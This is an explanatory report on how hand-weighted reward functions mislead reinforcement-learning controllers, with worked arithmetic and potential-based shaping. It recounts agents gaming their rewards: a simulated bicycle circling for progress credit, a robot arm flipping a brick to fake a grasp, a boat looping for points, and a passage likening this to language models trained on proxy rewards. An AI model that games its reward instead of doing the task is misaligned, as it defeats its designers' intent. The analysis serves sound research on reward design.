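# Failures of hand-weighted multi-term reward functions in robotic and simulated control

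## How a weighted sum of rewards directs a controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a score called the reward. Engineers use this method to train controllers for walking robots, robot arms, drones and simulated vehicles. In robotics, the reward is usually a sum of several measured quantities, each multiplied by a weight that an engineer picked by hand. The trained controller maximizes this sum, which is sometimes highest for behaviour that nobody wanted.

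### States, actions and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, sets out the vocabulary used here. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives the current state (for a robot, its joint angles, velocities and other sensor readings) and selects an action, such as the voltage for each motor. One step later, it receives the new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training means changing the policy.

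An episode is one run of the task, from a start state until success, failure or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Learning algorithms maximize the expected return, not the next reward, so a policy that gets less reward now can still have a higher expected return if it gets enough more later.

Most algorithms also discount. They multiply a reward that arrives *k* steps ahead by γ^(k−1), where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1:

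return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost fully, and when γ = 0, only the next reward counts. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the discount factor as part of the objective, on a par with the reward. Control engineers usually minimize a cost, whereas reinforcement learning maximizes a reward. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the problems described below also affect cost functions.

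### The weighted sum

The standard form of a hand-designed reward is

reward = w₁ × term₁ + w₂ × term₂ + … + wₙ × termₙ

Each term is a quantity that the simulator can compute at every step, each w is its weight, and a negative weight makes the term a penalty. mjlab's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a current robot-learning framework, describes software that applies the formula literally. It runs through a list of named functions, multiplies each result by its weight and adds up the products. The page's short example pairs a survival bonus of weight 1 with a torque penalty of weight −0.0001. The effect of a weight depends on the typical size of its term, and the torque term can be large because it adds up squared forces. If a dozen joints exert 30 units each, the sum is 10,800 and the penalty is 1.08 per step, slightly more than the bonus.

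*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reward for humanoid walking with 17 weighted terms, plus a separate safety reward for the robot's height, attitude and balance. Some of the 17:

| What the term concerns | Measured quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Forward velocity close to its target | 1, rising to 3 |
| Gait | Symmetry between the legs | 3 |
| Gait | Slipping of a foot on the ground | −1 |
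| Posture | Upright torso | 1.8 |
| Posture | Body height close to nominal | 1 |
| Effort | Squared action | −0.1 |
| Smoothness | Squared change in action since the last step | −0.15 |
| Survival | A constant for every step (the alive bonus) | 0.05 |

Progress terms reward advancing the task. Effort terms, also called control costs, limit energy use, and smoothness terms reduce jitter, which a simulated motor tolerates but a real one may not. Posture terms encourage stable gaits. Safety terms penalize falls, collisions and joints pushed past their limits. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) describes the effects of leaving a group out for a stair-climbing robot with wheels and propellers. A reward for distance alone gave the robot no guidance on surviving the impact when a wheel hits a step, while posture rewards can favour standing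 still.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that rewards for humanoid robots have often had more than 20 terms. They used fewer than ten, partly because each extra term adds a weight to tune.

Sutton and Barto come close to recommending that designers reward only success. They would reward a chess program only for winning, since a program rewarded for captures might learn to capture pieces and lose, and they describe the reward as a way to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In practice, an untrained robot moves more or less at random and almost never completes the task, so it receives a long string of zero rewards that give it no information about what to try next. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a reward given only for completion (a sparse reward) may match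 the designer's intent but be too rare to learn from, while a reward at every step (a dense reward) is easier to optimize but may bias the objective.

The usual compromise is shaping, which gives partial credit for behaviour that seems to lead towards success. *RoboBallet* (2025), which studied several robot arms reaching for targets in a shared space, instead kept the sparse reward and rewrote failed episodes as if some of the targets had been where the arms happened to go. This worked about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form of shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, as the simulated bicycle case will show.

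Rewarding success alone is often not enough. In Sutton and Barto's example, a pick-and-place robot receives +1 for each object it places and a small penalty at each step for jerky motion.

### Weights as exchange rates

When a reward function adds two terms, their weights determine how much of one offsets a given amount of the other. Suppose each metre of progress adds 1 to the return and each collision subtracts 5. A policy that collides once and thereby travels 6 extra metres then has a higher return than one that avoids the collision. If the collision gains fewer than 5 metres, it lowers the return. The designer may never have considered this trade-off, and may have chosen 5 because it seemed like a heavy penalty next to 1. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change how policies rank, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights.

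OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an announcement of test environments for safe learning, describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. OpenAI proposed that the designer set an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it. The designer still has to judge what rate is acceptable, but a collision rate is easier to discuss than a fine in units of reward.

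Choosing weights is hard when the quantities have no common unit. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) observe that even "obeying the law" combines fines, hours lost in court and perhaps time in prison. They suspect that designers set weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to convert between such units. They suggest expressing everything in money, as the US Department of Transportation already does for small risks of death ($11.6 million per statistical life in 2020).

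A weighted sum also gives separate credit for reaching the destination and for not crashing, even when success requires both, and no choice of weights changes this. The reward for the stair-climbing robot instead required conditions to hold jointly, so that a robot lying fallen near the goal would not score like one that had finished the climb.

### Small rewards that add up

A one-off reward's influence on the controller depends on how long the other terms accumulate. Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and a robot earns 0.1 for every step it stays upright and 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Standing still to the end earns 20. Walking to the goal in 50 steps earns 5 in bonuses and 10 for the goal, for a total of 15. Standing still therefore earns more, even though the goal reward is a hundred times the per-step bonus. The best policy, if the robot can time it, is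 to wait beside the goal and step in on the last step, which earns 30. Experienced designers also forget to multiply per-step rewards by the number of steps, as a later section describes.

The bonus conflicts with the goal only because reaching the goal stops the bonus. Sutton and Barto show this in two exercises that add a constant *c* to every reward. In a task that never ends, this raises the value of every state by *c*/(1 − γ) and changes no choices. In a task with episodes, the policy affects the number of steps, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones, however they end. To guard against this, the designers of the stair-climbing robot measured how much reward it collected per step while making no progress, mostly from posture and propeller terms, and set one of the reward's coefficients to match.

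Control frequency matters for the same reason. A controller that acts 200 times a second collects a per-step bonus four times as often as one that acts 50 times a second. To keep the totals for continuous terms steady, mjlab by default multiplies every term by the duration of a step. This also makes the size of one-time rewards and penalties depend on the control frequency. A penalty of 10 for falling shrinks to 0.2 at 50 steps a second and to 0.05 at 200, while the rewards for staying up add up to the same total at both frequencies.

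Discounting and episode length shift these comparisons without any change of weight. For the robot with the 0.1 bonus:

| Discount factor | Step limit | Return for standing still | Return for reaching the goal at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 8.7 | 10.1 |

The order flips if the designer halves the time limit or lowers the discount factor γ from 0.995 to 0.99. A bonus of 0.1 collected at every step forever has a discounted value of 0.1/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 10, the same as the reward for reaching the goal.

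Heavier discounting made the task succeed here, but it can also make a task fail. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a corridor of six positions in which the five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while circling forever costs 1 per step. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and circling has infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling costs 10 and reaching the goal costs about 11.4, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. The best choice can also switch and then switch back as the discount factor increases. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch is best for very small and very large discount factors, and the other is best in between.

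In practice the horizons are short. Seo and colleagues found a discount factor of 0.97 helpful for simple walking and 0.99 helpful for imitating whole-body human motion. Their walking episodes lasted up to 20 seconds. At 50 steps a second, a discount factor of 0.97 reduces a reward five seconds away to about one two-thousandth of its value, so a bonus for arriving would have to be very large to influence the controller that far ahead.

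### Wrong measure, missing term, wrong weight

Rewards of this form go wrong in three ways. First, a term may measure the wrong thing. The stair-climbing robot's designers caught one such error in advance. The usual effort penalty is the size of the action, so it penalizes wheel and propeller commands of equal magnitude equally, though they draw very different amounts of power. The designers replaced it with calibrated estimates of electrical energy.

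Or a term may be missing. A driving reward that counts progress and ignores the passengers is indifferent to how hard the car brakes.

The weights can also be wrong when every term is sound. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) reports an agent with three penalties, one for time and one each for accelerating backward and forward. When the weight on time was too low, the agent learned to do nothing, which avoided both acceleration penalties. The weight on time was zero in those runs, which is equivalent to leaving the term out, so the example could also be classed as a missing term. Overlapping terms also blur the distinction between wrong weights and wrong terms. Knox and colleagues give the example of a collision penalty alongside a penalty for repair costs, which together penalize the same damage twice.

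Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort these faults slightly differently. Their "misweighting" is the wrong-weight fault, in which the designer's reward and the true reward contain the same desiderata but give them different relative importance. They split faulty measurement into "ontological" errors, where the reward uses a different measure to capture the same concept (average speed instead of commuting time), and errors of "scope", where it covers only part of the domain (highways but not local streets). They class an epidemic-control reward that ignores political cost as an ontological error, whereas this report classes it as a missing term.

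Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People usually apply it to proxies, which track the goal until someone optimizes them. Wrong weights can cause failures even when every term remains an accurate measure. In the example of metres and collisions, the simulator can count both perfectly, and the designer does want more of one and fewer of the other. The trained policy still drives into things because the penalty for a collision equals the reward for only 5 metres of travel. A policy that sacrifices one term for another is not necessarily faulty, though. As Knox and colleagues point out, trading off correctly weighted terms that measure real outcomes improves the overall result, as when a car burns more fuel to avoid a crash.

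### Bad optimum or failed learning

A trained robot may misbehave because its reward gives the unwanted behaviour a higher return than the intended behaviour, and the agent has found this bad optimum. It may also misbehave because of a failure of learning, in which better behaviour would earn a higher return but the agent has not learned it.

More training or a stronger algorithm may free a stuck agent, but it makes matters worse when the optimum itself is bad. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

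Raising a penalty to correct the optimal behaviour can stop a controller from learning that behaviour. Suppose a completed trip of 10 metres earns 10, staying parked earns zero, and a novice driver collides on every second trip but still arrives. With a fine of 5 per collision, the novice averages 7.5 per trip, so it keeps driving and can improve. The designer then raises the fine to 50 to reduce collisions. A skilled driver who collides once in a hundred trips would average 9.5, so the optimum is now sensible. But the novice averages −15, and the nearest improvement is to stop moving. Knox and colleagues call this trap a "conservative local optimum". Designers can avoid it by starting with a low penalty and raising it as the driving improves, so that only the final weights define the task. Seo and colleagues do much the same with their humanoids, increasing the penalties over the course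 of training.

To test whether the reward or the learning is at fault, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded run that contains the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two runs. If the bad run scores higher, the reward is probably at fault. If the corrected run scores higher, the learning is suspect. The test is easy wherever someone can write down a plausible corrected run, but it needs returns, which researchers often don't report. Of eight papers on autonomous driving with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, three reported the return of their trained policies.

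## A simulated bicycle that circled to collect progress rewards

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle, and then to balance it while riding to a goal. Balancing needed only a penalty for falling. For the ride to the goal, they added a reward for progress, and the bicycle rode in circles.

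### Learning to balance

Randløv (1998) describes the simulator in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle"). The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which made its equations of motion easier to derive but the bicycle harder to ride. At each time step, the agent received five numbers: the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the frame's lean. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the centre of mass to one side. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Randløv that uses the same bicycle, gives nine possible combinations of these choices and a reward of −1 when the bicycle falls and 0 at every other step.

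The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates the return that follows each action in each state. After every step, it adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state and action, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum (half the way in the later paper's settings). The number λ (lambda) controls how much of each correction also goes to the choices made in the preceding steps, with older choices getting less. This matters for a bicycle because the mistake that causes a fall happens some time before it. If the agent turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, and falls over, the single −1 does not show which turn was wrong.

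In the first 151 rides of one training run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Later in the run, the agent could cover 30 or 40 metres before it fell. Randløv stopped training once an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds, or 2.8 kilometres, which took about 500 falls on average. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) reports that an earlier reinforcement-learning bicycle, almost certainly this one, still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides. The counts of 500 and 1,700 may come from different versions of the learning program.

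### Rewarded for approaching, free to retreat

The goal in the second task was 1,000 metres from the start. The agent began by falling over every few metres, so a reward only for arriving would have been useless. Randløv and Alstrøm instead rewarded it for driving towards the goal. In their first experiments they "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*), and the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

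Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and loses that distance during the other half, so each lap earns about 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000, but only once. The circling bicycle passes that total on its seventeenth lap, after about 3.2 kilometres and 19 minutes.

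This sum leaves out discounting, which makes the case less clear-cut. The straight ride yields a reward of 1 per metre and the circle about a third of that, so the straight ride stays ahead until well after it has reached the goal. Randløv's later paper used a discount factor of 0.99 for balancing, at which a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of its value. If the goal experiments used anything similar, rewards 19 minutes away were negligible, and circling was probably not the best policy under that reward. Circling still yielded a net reward, and the agent may have found nothing better. Cook's remark about straight lines fits this reading, since a bicycle that cannot hold a straight course will curve, and this function rewarded it for half of every loop. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that the reinforcement function "actually rewarded" the circling, which is a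 weaker claim than that circling was optimal.

The 1998 paper points to the missing penalty for driving away from the goal as the cause of the circling, but later accounts differ. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, slides for a course at Brown University, blames a reward for balancing that accumulates until it outweighs the reward for arriving, so that the agent circles to avoid a risky turn towards the goal. A reward like that can do harm, and it is why the robot in the previous section, with its bonus of 0.1 for every upright step, did better by standing still. But in the balancing task as Randløv describes it, staying upright earned no reward that could accumulate.

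The two diagnoses call for different repairs. If a balancing bonus were at fault, the designer could shrink it until reaching the goal earned more reward than continuing to ride, though Parr says balancing reward scales this way is tricky in practice. Shrinking the progress reward would not have helped in the same way, because halving it halves the net reward from each lap but leaves it positive.

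Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined task with two neural networks, one to keep the bicycle upright and one to steer it towards the goal. They took the idea of building up a skill in stages from behavioural psychology, where it is called shaping. In Parr's example, a trainer teaching a dog to fetch slippers first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and then for picking them up. The trainer can stop rewarding the first step once the dog does it reliably. A fixed term in a reward function keeps rewarding the early stage throughout training, so the agent can go on collecting a reward that was meant only as guidance. To remove that incentive, the designer has to change the reward, because dividing the work between two networks leaves the incentive in place.

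*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses a soccer robot with a similar fault. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, as a step towards scoring. Instead of trying to score, the robot stayed beside the ball and touched it repeatedly, "vibrating" in Parr's retelling.

### A loop that pays, and one that doesn't

Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to a road with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions, forward or back, has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. The direct route from the first position takes three moves and then the final one, for an undiscounted return of 97.

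To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move. A forward move now earns 2, and a backward move still earns -1. An agent that moves one position forward and then one back makes no progress but gains 1. Without a time limit, it can repeat this indefinitely, so there is no best time to stop and go to the goal.

The remedy is to subtract 3 from every backward move as well:

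| Reward | Forward move | Backward move | One lap (forward and back) | Direct route to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 added for approaching | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| 3 added for approaching, 3 subtracted for retreating | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With this penalty for retreating, a lap lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added anything. An agent that makes one lap and then rides to the goal gets 104 instead of 106, and under the original reward it would have got 95 instead of 97. The added terms contribute 9 on both routes. The agent still gets a reward for each forward step, which it needs early in training, but the penalty for retreating cancels the reward for covering the same ground again.

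Discounting can hide the fault in the second row. With a discount factor of 0.99, going directly to the goal returns about 103 and circling forever returns about 51, so the best policy is the intended one. At 0.999, circling is better, returning about 501 compared with about 106 for the direct route. A designer who tested the flawed reward at 0.99 might find nothing wrong, then see the bicycle circle after raising the discount factor for an unrelated reason.

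### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues generalized this remedy. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. On the road above, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. For each move from a state *s* to a next state *s′*, the designer then adds to the original reward

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

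where γ is the same discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. Without discounting, F is simply the rise in potential, which is negative when the agent retreats. A shaping term of this form is potential-based. Ng and colleagues proved that adding one leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential.

The proof takes a few lines. Let an agent pass through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The shaping term contributes to its return

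[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(*s*₁) with a plus sign, and the second, once multiplied out, contains γΦ(*s*₁) with a minus sign, so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(*s*₂) and to every later term except the last. After *T* steps, what remains is

γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero as *T* grows. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the differences between their returns stay the same. Klassen remarks that a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

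For the soccer robot, the designer could set the potential to 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Gaining contact then adds 1 to the reward and losing it subtracts 1 (ignoring the discount), so the robot gains nothing by vibrating against the ball. Parr suggests checking cycles because, without discounting, a safe shaping term must add up to zero over any sequence of moves that returns to its starting state. Anyone can check a proposed reward this way before training by imagining a behaviour that ends where it began and adding up the reward it collects.

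The theorem holds for any potential, but some help much more than others. The ideal is the optimal value function, which gives the return the best policy would get from each state. With that as the potential, the best achievable shaped return is zero from every state, and the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew this function wouldn't need to train anything, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of it. Ng and colleagues tested one such estimate on a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and a move went as intended with probability 0.8. They estimated that an attempted step towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance divided by 0.8. In another test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. The agent could collect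 each flag, and be rewarded for it, only once.

A poor guess can slow learning by sending the agent to explore unpromising places. Parr also cites Wiewiora's result that shaping with a potential has the same effect as using that potential as the learning algorithm's initial estimate of the values, so the potential acts as a first guess that experience then corrects.

### What "necessary" means here

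Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping term does not have the potential-based form, there is some task in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy look best. This result does not prove that the term does harm in every task, or in the one at hand.

On Klassen's road, a bonus of 1 for each forward move, with nothing subtracted for a backward move, is not potential-based. A lap then totals −1 (the penalties for the two moves subtract 2 and the bonus adds 1), so circling still loses and the direct route is still best. Any bonus below 2 is harmless on this road. But if the penalty for each move were only 0.4, the same bonus of 1 would make every lap earn 0.2. Only the potential-based form is safe without knowledge of the penalties and how the environment responds to actions. A designer who knows both may be able to use other terms safely. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this, describing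 their condition as necessary "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

Rescaling the whole reward, such as multiplying both weights by ten in the previous section, is always harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this kind of analysis from optimal policies to other objects that researchers compute from a reward function, and lists the reward changes that leave each one unchanged.

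### Wrong weights stay wrong

Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, even if that policy is bad. In the previous section's example, a policy that collided once to gain 6 metres had a return 1 higher than the other policy's. Adding any potential-based term to that reward shifts both returns by the same amount, so the colliding policy stays ahead by 1. To reverse the ranking, the designer has to change the penalty for a collision.

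So before using the theorem, a designer has to decide which reward terms describe the goal and which only help the robot learn. This was easy for the bicycle, because the reward for progress was only there to help it learn to reach its destination. It is harder for a walking robot with 17 reward terms. A reward for keeping the torso upright may only help the robot learn not to fall, or an upright torso may be part of the goal, because the robot carries a camera or people will stand near it.

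Energy penalties fail the cycle check because a robot that swings its arm out and back returns to its starting state, but the penalties for the energy it used do not cancel. A posture reward also fails, since a robot that stands motionless stays in the same state and collects the reward at every step. Either term can therefore change which policy is best, and designers usually add it for that purpose, to get a robot that uses less power or stands straighter. A designer could turn the posture reward into a potential, so that the robot gains reward by straightening up and loses it by slumping. That would be safe and might help the robot learn to walk, but the best policy would be the same as with no posture reward. If the robot could do the task equally well in a crouch, it would have no lasting reason to stand upright. To give the robot a real preference for standing, the designer needs a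 term that can change the best policy, and the weight chosen for that term can be wrong.

### Where episodes end

In the proof, the final potential vanished because the sum covered infinitely many steps. Robot episodes end, often at different times and in different states, so the remaining term γᵀΦ(*s*_T) can favour one policy over another.

A shaping term can make falling worthwhile even when it has the approved potential-based form at every step. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal, with a potential equal to minus the remaining distance and no discounting. If it stands still until time runs out, the shaping term adds up to 0. If it lunges forward and falls after 6 metres, which ends the episode, the shaping term adds up to 6. With a penalty of 5 for falling, the robot scores 1 for lunging and 0 for standing still.

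Counting the potential as zero once an episode ends, however it ends, fixes this. Klassen states the condition for tasks without discounting, but it also works with discounting because it removes the entire leftover. For this robot, the shaping term then adds up to 10 whether it arrives, falls or runs out of time. The last step of the lunge earns 4 in shaping reward, but a robot that stands still receives 10 when time runs out, so shaping gives falling no advantage and the penalty of 5 again makes it the worse choice. Removing the reward for the fall because it looks wrong, or forgetting the one at the time limit, breaks the guarantee.

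In a task that never ends, an alive bonus of *c* per step is potential-based, because giving every state the same potential, −*c*/(1 − γ), makes F equal to *c* at each step. This agrees with Sutton and Barto's exercise on added constants. If the episode can end, the zero-potential rule requires a reward of *c*/(1 − γ) on the last step, to make up for the bonuses the agent will no longer collect. Alive bonuses normally come without that last reward, which is why they can change what the robot does.

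### Use in current robotics

Parr claims in lecture slides that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper, and that the method is still in use, though people sometimes leave out the discount. Leaving it out distorts the reward slightly, because the simpler term Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) equals the correct one plus (1 − γ)Φ(*s′*), a steady reward for being in states with a high potential. On Klassen's road with a discount factor of 0.99, this extra reward is at most 0.09 per move, compared with a penalty of 1 for moving. It would matter more where the other rewards are small or the potentials are large.

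"Everybody" is too strong for robotics. The 17-term humanoid reward of 2026 adds reward for posture, gait and speed at every step, and the terms listed in the previous section would all fail the cycle check. mjlab accepts any function the designer supplies, so the designer has to notice whether a term rewards a state or a change of state. Controllers trained on a reward that combines balance, speed and steering now run on real bicycles. Published driving rewards also contain shaping terms, which a later section examines. Language models that write rewards can still produce bonuses that an agent collects repeatedly.

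One reason is probably that the theorem suits tasks with a clear, rarely achieved goal, such as riding to a distant point, and many robot designers work on other kinds of tasks. In walking, for example, the robot can make some progress from early in training, and most of the reward terms describe how it should move, so the designer wants them to affect the final policy.

Research on potentials has meanwhile focused on the effort of designing them. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) observe that a potential must be designed carefully for each task to avoid hindering training. They use the agent's current estimate of the value function as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to supply one. This is a natural choice because the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which the agent is already trying to estimate. The proof above assumes a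 fixed potential, but this one changes as the agent learns, and they separately analyze whether learning converges.

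## Block stacking and a boat race in which partial credit beat the task

A robot arm stacking one brick on another has to reach the first brick, pick it up and set it down on the second, and a designer can give partial credit for each stage. Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind did this with a simulated arm in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). Under one version of their reward, the arm collected the credit for picking up a brick by turning it over. Four months earlier, OpenAI had described a boat-racing agent that scored points by repeatedly hitting the same targets.

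### Credit for reaching, grasping and stacking

The simulated arm had six joints and three fingers, and the policy set the speed of all nine. Each episode began with two Lego Duplo bricks on a table and lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The simplest reward was 1 for every step at which the first brick sat on the second, and 0 otherwise. To give an untrained arm something to learn from, Popov and colleagues added credit for earlier stages:

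| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside an imaginary box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is in place on the second, within a set tolerance in each direction | 1 |

At each step, the agent receives only the value of the most advanced stage whose condition it meets, not a weighted sum across stages. The values still set a trade-off between stages, because four steps of grasping earn as much as one step of stacking.

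The fullest version also had two terms that varied smoothly with distance. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the first brick, and the other raised the grasp reward from 0.25 towards 0.5 as the lifted brick approached its place on the second brick. Both used the formula 1 − tanh²(*w* × distance), which equals 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by *w*.

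Popov and colleagues trained ten agents on each version. They then repeated the experiment with some episodes starting with the brick already in the gripper:

| Reward | Both bricks always start on the table | Some episodes start with a brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stack only | No progress | No progress |
| Grasp and stack | Learned to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learned the whole task |
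| Reach, grasp and stack | Learned to grasp sooner, but got no further | Better results |
| All three, with the smooth terms | Learned the whole task | Learned it faster and more reliably |

The trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. Learning the whole task took fewer than 10 million steps, which would take under ten hours on 16 real robots.

Under the published values, stacking is clearly the best policy. Without discounting or the smaller rewards for reaching, an arm that lifts the brick at step 30 and holds it until the episode ends earns 0.25 for each of 120 steps, or 30. If it stacks the brick at step 70 instead, it earns 10 for holding and 80 for the stack, or 90 in total. The agents that stopped at grasping missed most of the available reward.

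### The flipped brick

While Popov and colleagues were designing their reward, an agent earned the grasp reward by flipping the brick over. They describe the grasp height of 3 cm as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick", but the program was measuring height from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, identify that point as the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick puts this face on top, a full brick's height above the table, and if that passes the threshold, the agent gets the reward without holding anything.

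The evidence for this is a sentence in the 2017 paper and a video. Popov and colleagues list the flip among several failures they encountered while designing the reward's components, but they don't report how many agents did it or which stage values they were using. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 account could give the impression that the reward rose with the height of the bottom face, but in the published function the grasp reward is a fixed amount above 3 cm. A reward that kept rising would have favoured putting the upside-down brick on top of the other one.

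In their 2020 account, Krakovna and colleagues also treat the height of the bottom face as a description of the finished task. They write that a fuller description would require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. In the 2017 reward, the height only had to indicate a grasp, and a separate condition tested for a stack, so the repair could be smaller. Popov and colleagues call the reference point wrong, which implies that they moved it, but they don't report where. The brick's centre, which they used in the other conditions, would have worked, since turning a brick over leaves its centre at about the same height.

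If the stage values were the published ones, flipping the brick was never the best policy, because it earned at most 0.25 per step and a stack earned 1. In that case, a reward term measured the wrong thing, and the agent also failed to learn the better policy. The first fault made the second more likely, because an agent that flips bricks gets no practice at carrying them.

Another agent picked up the brick properly but did not stack it, because letting go would have ended the grasp reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose 60 steps remain, and setting the brick down takes 10 steps without reward. Holding on earns 0.25 per step, or 15 in total. An attempt to stack earns 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it is worth making only if the success rate is above 30%, which an agent early in training does not reach. The smooth term makes this trade-off worse, because holding the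 brick close to its destination earns up to 0.5 per step, which raises the required success rate to as much as 60%. Yet only the version with the smooth terms taught the whole task from the normal start, probably because it brought the brick to a place where an accidental stack was likely.

### The boat that never finished

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean racing well.

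The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to reach each target just as the target reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average. Its score was also higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

The game's makers chose these points for human players who also wanted to win the race. OpenAI did not tune them, and no robot was involved. Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward, which describes their effect on the agent but not their origin. The boat race is therefore a related case, and weak evidence about how often engineers get their own rewards wrong. It does show that an agent can collect a repeatable bonus instead of completing the task, and a later robot reward had the same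 fault.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) sees no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a confusing reward for being helpful. Both are examples of the general problem of imperfect proxies, but the fault in CoastRunners was narrower and easier to repair.

### Which repair fits which fault

Flipping the brick met the reward condition without necessarily leaving the arm ready for the next stage. The boat's hits were all genuine, but it could earn the same bonus without limit, much as the bicycle earned progress on every lap. A better learning algorithm might have moved on from flipping bricks to stacking them, because stacking earned more. In the boat game, the reward would still not have favored finishing the race.

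A stricter reward condition suits the brick task. The designer can measure height from the brick's centre, or also require the fingers to be touching the brick. A stricter definition of a hit would not help with the boat, because every hit in the lagoon would still count. Stricter conditions also do not solve a third problem that Popov and colleagues met, in which the arm grasped the brick firmly but in a way that made stacking impossible. Each added requirement also makes the reward rarer, and their agents learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone.

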